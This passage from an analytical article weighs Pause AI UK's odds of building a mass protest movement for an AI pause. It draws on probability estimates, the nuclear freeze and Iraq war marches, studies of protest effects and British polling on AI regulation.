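The other path is a mass movement whose protests keep doubling in size until a million people march in Westminster and the prime minister agrees to negotiate. The last jump in numbers follows a serious but not existential AI disaster that convinces millions of people they are in danger.

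This reflects a simple model of public opinion. Miller imagines that the amount of evidence people would need before worrying about superhuman AI follows a bell curve. As AI becomes more capable, more people have enough evidence to worry. In this model, people become worried mainly because of AI progress, and the group's job is to organise those who already are. The group therefore leaves mass publicity largely to others.

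### The argument over half a per cent

Michaël Trazzi, whose documentary about the Californian AI bill Pause AI UK had screened in Parliament, put rough numbers on the second path. He gave a 50 per cent chance that the protests would keep doubling, 10 per cent that a disaster would enlarge them enough, and 10 per cent that the government would respond as the scenario requires:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005, or half a per cent.

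Without a disaster, he expected steady doubling to produce a march of only about 10,000 by early 2029, so the disaster would have to multiply the crowd a hundredfold.

Miller replied that the last two factors are not independent, because a government that has just seen an AI disaster is much more likely to negotiate. He thought the chance of a response after a disaster was "fairly high" and put the chance of a disaster at about 30 per cent, though he was very uncertain about that figure.

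Multiplying the three numbers is correct only if each is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. Miller gave no figure for the government's response, but if "fairly high" means 50 per cent, the calculation becomes

0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.075, or 7.5 per cent.

That is 15 times Trazzi's estimate, and most of the difference comes from guesses about events that have never happened.

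Miller's objection is right, but it also reduces the credit due to the march. If a disaster makes ministers willing to negotiate, they might do so without a march of a million people. If the chance of negotiations after a disaster were 50 per cent with the march and 40 per cent without it, the march would add only 10 percentage points, and its contribution to the whole scenario would be 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 1.5 per cent. Trazzi made the related point that one would also have to ask whether such a march would happen without Pause AI, and how much influence Britain would have over a treaty.

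A small chance can still be worth pursuing if the benefit is large enough. Trazzi himself wanted the group funded and considered activism one of the most neglected kinds of AI safety work.

### What happened after a million people marched

AI campaigners most readily cite the nuclear freeze as a precedent. *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) traces it to a four-page proposal that the defence analyst Randall Forsberg published in 1980. She wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to simultaneously stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. The demand was easy to understand and did not require Americans to disarm alone.

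Activists first put the idea to voters in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts, where 59 per cent supported it. Later ballots covered about a third of the American electorate. In June 1982, roughly a million people marched to Central Park in New York.

The freeze campaign grew without a nuclear disaster. By Lovely's account, many people joined because the Reagan administration talked as if a nuclear war were survivable. Pause AI's surge in September 2026 also followed frightening statements by insiders, which suggests that Miller's mass movement might not need a catastrophe. But the freeze campaigners spent two years winning local votes before their big march, and British campaigners cannot put a national policy on a local ballot in the same way.

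Irreplaceable gives the march much of the credit, telling supporters that a million people filled Central Park and that Washington and Moscow then "stepped back from the brink". The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate did not. Reagan opposed the freeze and won 49 states in the 1984 election. In 1987, after a new Soviet leader had come to power, he signed a treaty abolishing one class of missile. The campaign never got the freeze, though it may well have made arms control more attractive to Reagan.

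The 2003 march against the invasion of Iraq is a more discouraging example from Britain. At least 750,000 people marched through London on 15 February, by the police's estimate, and the organisers claimed up to two million. British troops joined the invasion the next month. Although 139 Labour MPs had voted against the government, Tony Blair still had a majority in Parliament, so he was not obliged to give way to the marchers.

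But opening negotiations is a smaller concession than calling off a war. Burnham had already promised to seek a global agreement on AI safety without any march of that size. A huge crowd might persuade a prime minister to add a pause to the agenda, but it could not make the United States or China accept one.

### Using rain to measure a protest's effect

People protest most where a cause is already popular, so comparing places that had large protests with places that did not is a poor way to measure what the protests achieved. Andreas Madestam, Daniel Shoag and colleagues avoided this problem in *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), a study of the Tea Party, the American movement against taxes and government spending.

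On 15 April 2009, several hundred thousand people attended Tea Party rallies in more than 500 places. Researchers compared counties where it rained that day with counties that had been just as likely to get rain but stayed dry. Rain keeps people at home but has nothing to do with their politics, so any later political difference between the two groups of counties should be due to the size of the rallies.

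Counties where it didn't rain on the day of the Tea Party rallies had bigger turnouts and, afterwards, stronger local Tea Party groups and more support for the movement's views. Republicans also did better in those counties in the 2010 congressional elections, gaining an estimated 7 to 14 votes for every additional protester. Representatives from districts with large rallies later voted more conservatively.

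A weakness of this method is that weather may affect later politics in other ways. The political scientist Jonathan Mellon has catalogued nearly 200 variables that other studies linked to weather, any of which could in principle distort such a result. Researchers worry less about this when they use rain on a single day, as Madestam and colleagues did, than when they use a region's general climate.

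At 7 to 14 votes per marcher, 1,000 marchers in London would produce 7,000 to 14,000 votes, or about 11 to 22 in each of the 650 constituencies, which would almost never change a result. The real effect would probably be smaller, because Tea Party supporters could vote for Republican candidates who agreed with them, while no large British party wants a pause. The American rallies also took place in hundreds of towns, so people who met there could keep working together locally, whereas marchers who travel to London may know no other member where they live.

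The Tea Party result therefore supports Miller's plan for local groups more than his plan for one enormous march. Pause AI UK might gain more from 20 rallies of 50 people than from one of 1,000, though it would lose the picture of a crowd outside Downing Street.

### What changes politicians' minds

In *Demonstrating Power* (2017), Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave showed elected Belgian politicians television news items about a demonstration. Different politicians saw different versions, edited to vary how respectable, united, numerous and committed the protesters seemed. The politicians then said how important they thought the issue was, what position they would take and what they meant to do about it.

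Politicians took a protest more seriously when the crowd was large and when its members agreed with one another, and these two features had the most effect. This helps explain Pause AI UK's choice between marching with allies and marching alone. The February march gained numbers but lost unity, while November's was probably more united but still small by London standards. The experiment measured what politicians intended just after watching a short film, and those intentions may fade, especially when a party tells its MPs how to vote.

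There is also good evidence that contacting legislators directly can work. In *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole described an experiment with 148 Michigan state legislators who were about to vote on a bill against school bullying. Constituents phoned a randomly chosen group of them to ask them to support the bill. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for it.

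That is a large effect for a few phone calls, and encouraging for Miller's first path. But opposing bullying is popular and easy, and no rich industry was lobbying for the other side. An MP who already favours safer AI might sign a letter or table an amendment after hearing from 20 constituents, as several have done for Pause AI UK. Voting against the government to stop the training of frontier models is a much bigger step.

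Protests can also change the public's views, but usually not by much. In 2024 Johannes Brehm and Henri Gruhl compared Germans who happened to answer a long-running survey just before climate protests with others who answered just after. Among about 24,500 respondents, concern about climate change was 1.2 percentage points higher after the protests. Some of those protests were very large and led the national news. The British press hardly covered the London march, so it is unlikely to have had an effect that a poll could detect.

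### Public support and empty streets

Pause AI UK may not need to persuade many more people that superhuman AI is dangerous. In January 2025, YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence. Sixty per cent supported outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI, and 87 per cent supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems were safe before release. Only 9 per cent trusted the heads of technology companies to act in the public interest when discussing regulation.

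A sample of that size gives a margin of error of about two percentage points, but the wording matters more. People who rarely think about a subject tend to agree with a proposal that sounds cautious. Support might have been lower if the question had mentioned slower medical research or Chinese competition. ControlAI also had an interest in a high figure, though YouGov ran the survey. A ban on smarter-than-human AI is narrower than Pause AI's demand, since a pause would also stop companies from training systems better than today's but below human level.

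The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two research bodies with no such campaign, asked a milder question in late 2024. Of about 3,500 people surveyed in Britain, 72 per cent said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent two years earlier. Both surveys are too old to show how the break-in at Hugging Face or September's warnings affected British opinion.

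Taken literally, YouGov's 60 per cent is about 33 million adults. If 1,000 people marched in November, that was one in every 33,000 of them. Miller's bell curve describes how people become worried, but on these figures more than half of adults already supported a ban, so the harder problem is getting them to act.

This is partly because people can support a policy without caring much about it. Sloan noticed this in July, when the San Francisco march passed a stadium where fans were watching baseball, though Sloan thought most of them would agree more with the protesters than with the AI companies. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, people also worried more about present harms than about catastrophe, and the coach from Devon suggests that a threat close to home is a stronger reason to travel.

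Other people assume that someone else will deal with the problem. Walsroder Zeitung's *Warum die Sorge vor KI nur wenige Menschen auf die Straße treibt* (2026) ("Why worry about AI drives only a few people onto the streets") profiled Benjamin Schmidt, a 30-year-old who gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to campaign with Pause AI in Germany. As a student he had thought that superintelligence was at least 50 years away, that nobody would be foolish enough to build a computer they could not control, and that if somebody did, others would take care of it. Each belief was a reason to stay at home, and the last is especially hard to overcome because one more marcher makes almost no difference and everyone would benefit from a safe pause whether they marched or not.

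Third, people who are very worried about AI may still see no point in marching if they believe nobody can stop it. Huck described a prevailing story that AI is coming whether people like it or not and that they must adapt or be left behind. The marchers in San Francisco carried a banner reading "AI is not inevitable".

Most sympathisers may never be asked to march, and in one Dutch community few of those who were asked went. Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema studied a small community south of Amsterdam before a huge 1983 demonstration in The Hague against nuclear missiles. About three-quarters of the residents sympathised with the cause, and the organisers' appeals reached about three-quarters of those sympathisers. Only a sixth of the sympathisers they reached wanted to go, and only a third of those went, which is one in 18 of the sympathisers reached.

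At the same rate, an appeal to 20,000 supporters would produce about 1,100 marchers, close to the highest figure reported for November. The match may be a coincidence, since the number of British sign-ups is unknown. The rate may also be too high for AI, because the Dutch peace movement was at its peak and The Hague was a short journey away. Even at that rate, Pause AI UK would have to reach 18 million sympathisers to bring a million people to Westminster. That is more than half of the people who support a ban, going by YouGov's poll.
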